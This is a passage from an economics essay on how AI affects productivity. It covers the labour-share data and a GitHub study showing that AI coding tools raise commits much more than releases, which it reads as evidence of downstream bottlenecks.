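We can't tell from the figures which of Anthropic's scenarios we are in. All three start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. By 2029, growth of 5 or 15 per cent would be obvious, but the modest scenario might still go unnoticed because it adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth. An ordinary revision to the data is nearly that large. The Bureau's first estimate for the past year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below the revised one.

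Output per hour also rises when companies add more capital, so a boom in building data centres could lift it without any gain in TFP.

The labour share has fallen to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year, much less than productivity. This is what we would expect if machines were taking over tasks faster than new work appeared. But profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose by 18.7 per cent over the same period, and companies can earn higher profits for many reasons besides automation. (The Bureau's measure also differs from the 60 per cent in Anthropic's model, so we should compare only the changes.)

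#### More code, fewer releases

Software offers a more direct test of weak links, because developers leave a record of each step from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, their activity had grown as follows:

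| Stage | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by 180 per cent, but releases rise by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not.

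This is some of the best evidence so far that large gains in one task can turn into small gains in the final product. But it covers only one industry, and the elasticity between stages of programming may differ from the one between farming and medicine. Part of the drop may also come from measuring output in lines of code. If AI writes longer code for the same job, this measure exaggerates how much more developers got done, and so the size of the bottleneck. The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. App use may be weak because the additional apps aren't very good or because people need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

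A study of tools from 2022 to 2026 also cannot show whether humans will keep doing the stages they do now. At the company that He and colleagues followed, AI quickly took over much of the code review. If that happens at every stage, releases could quickly catch up with commits. The next bottleneck would then be customers' limited time to use new software.
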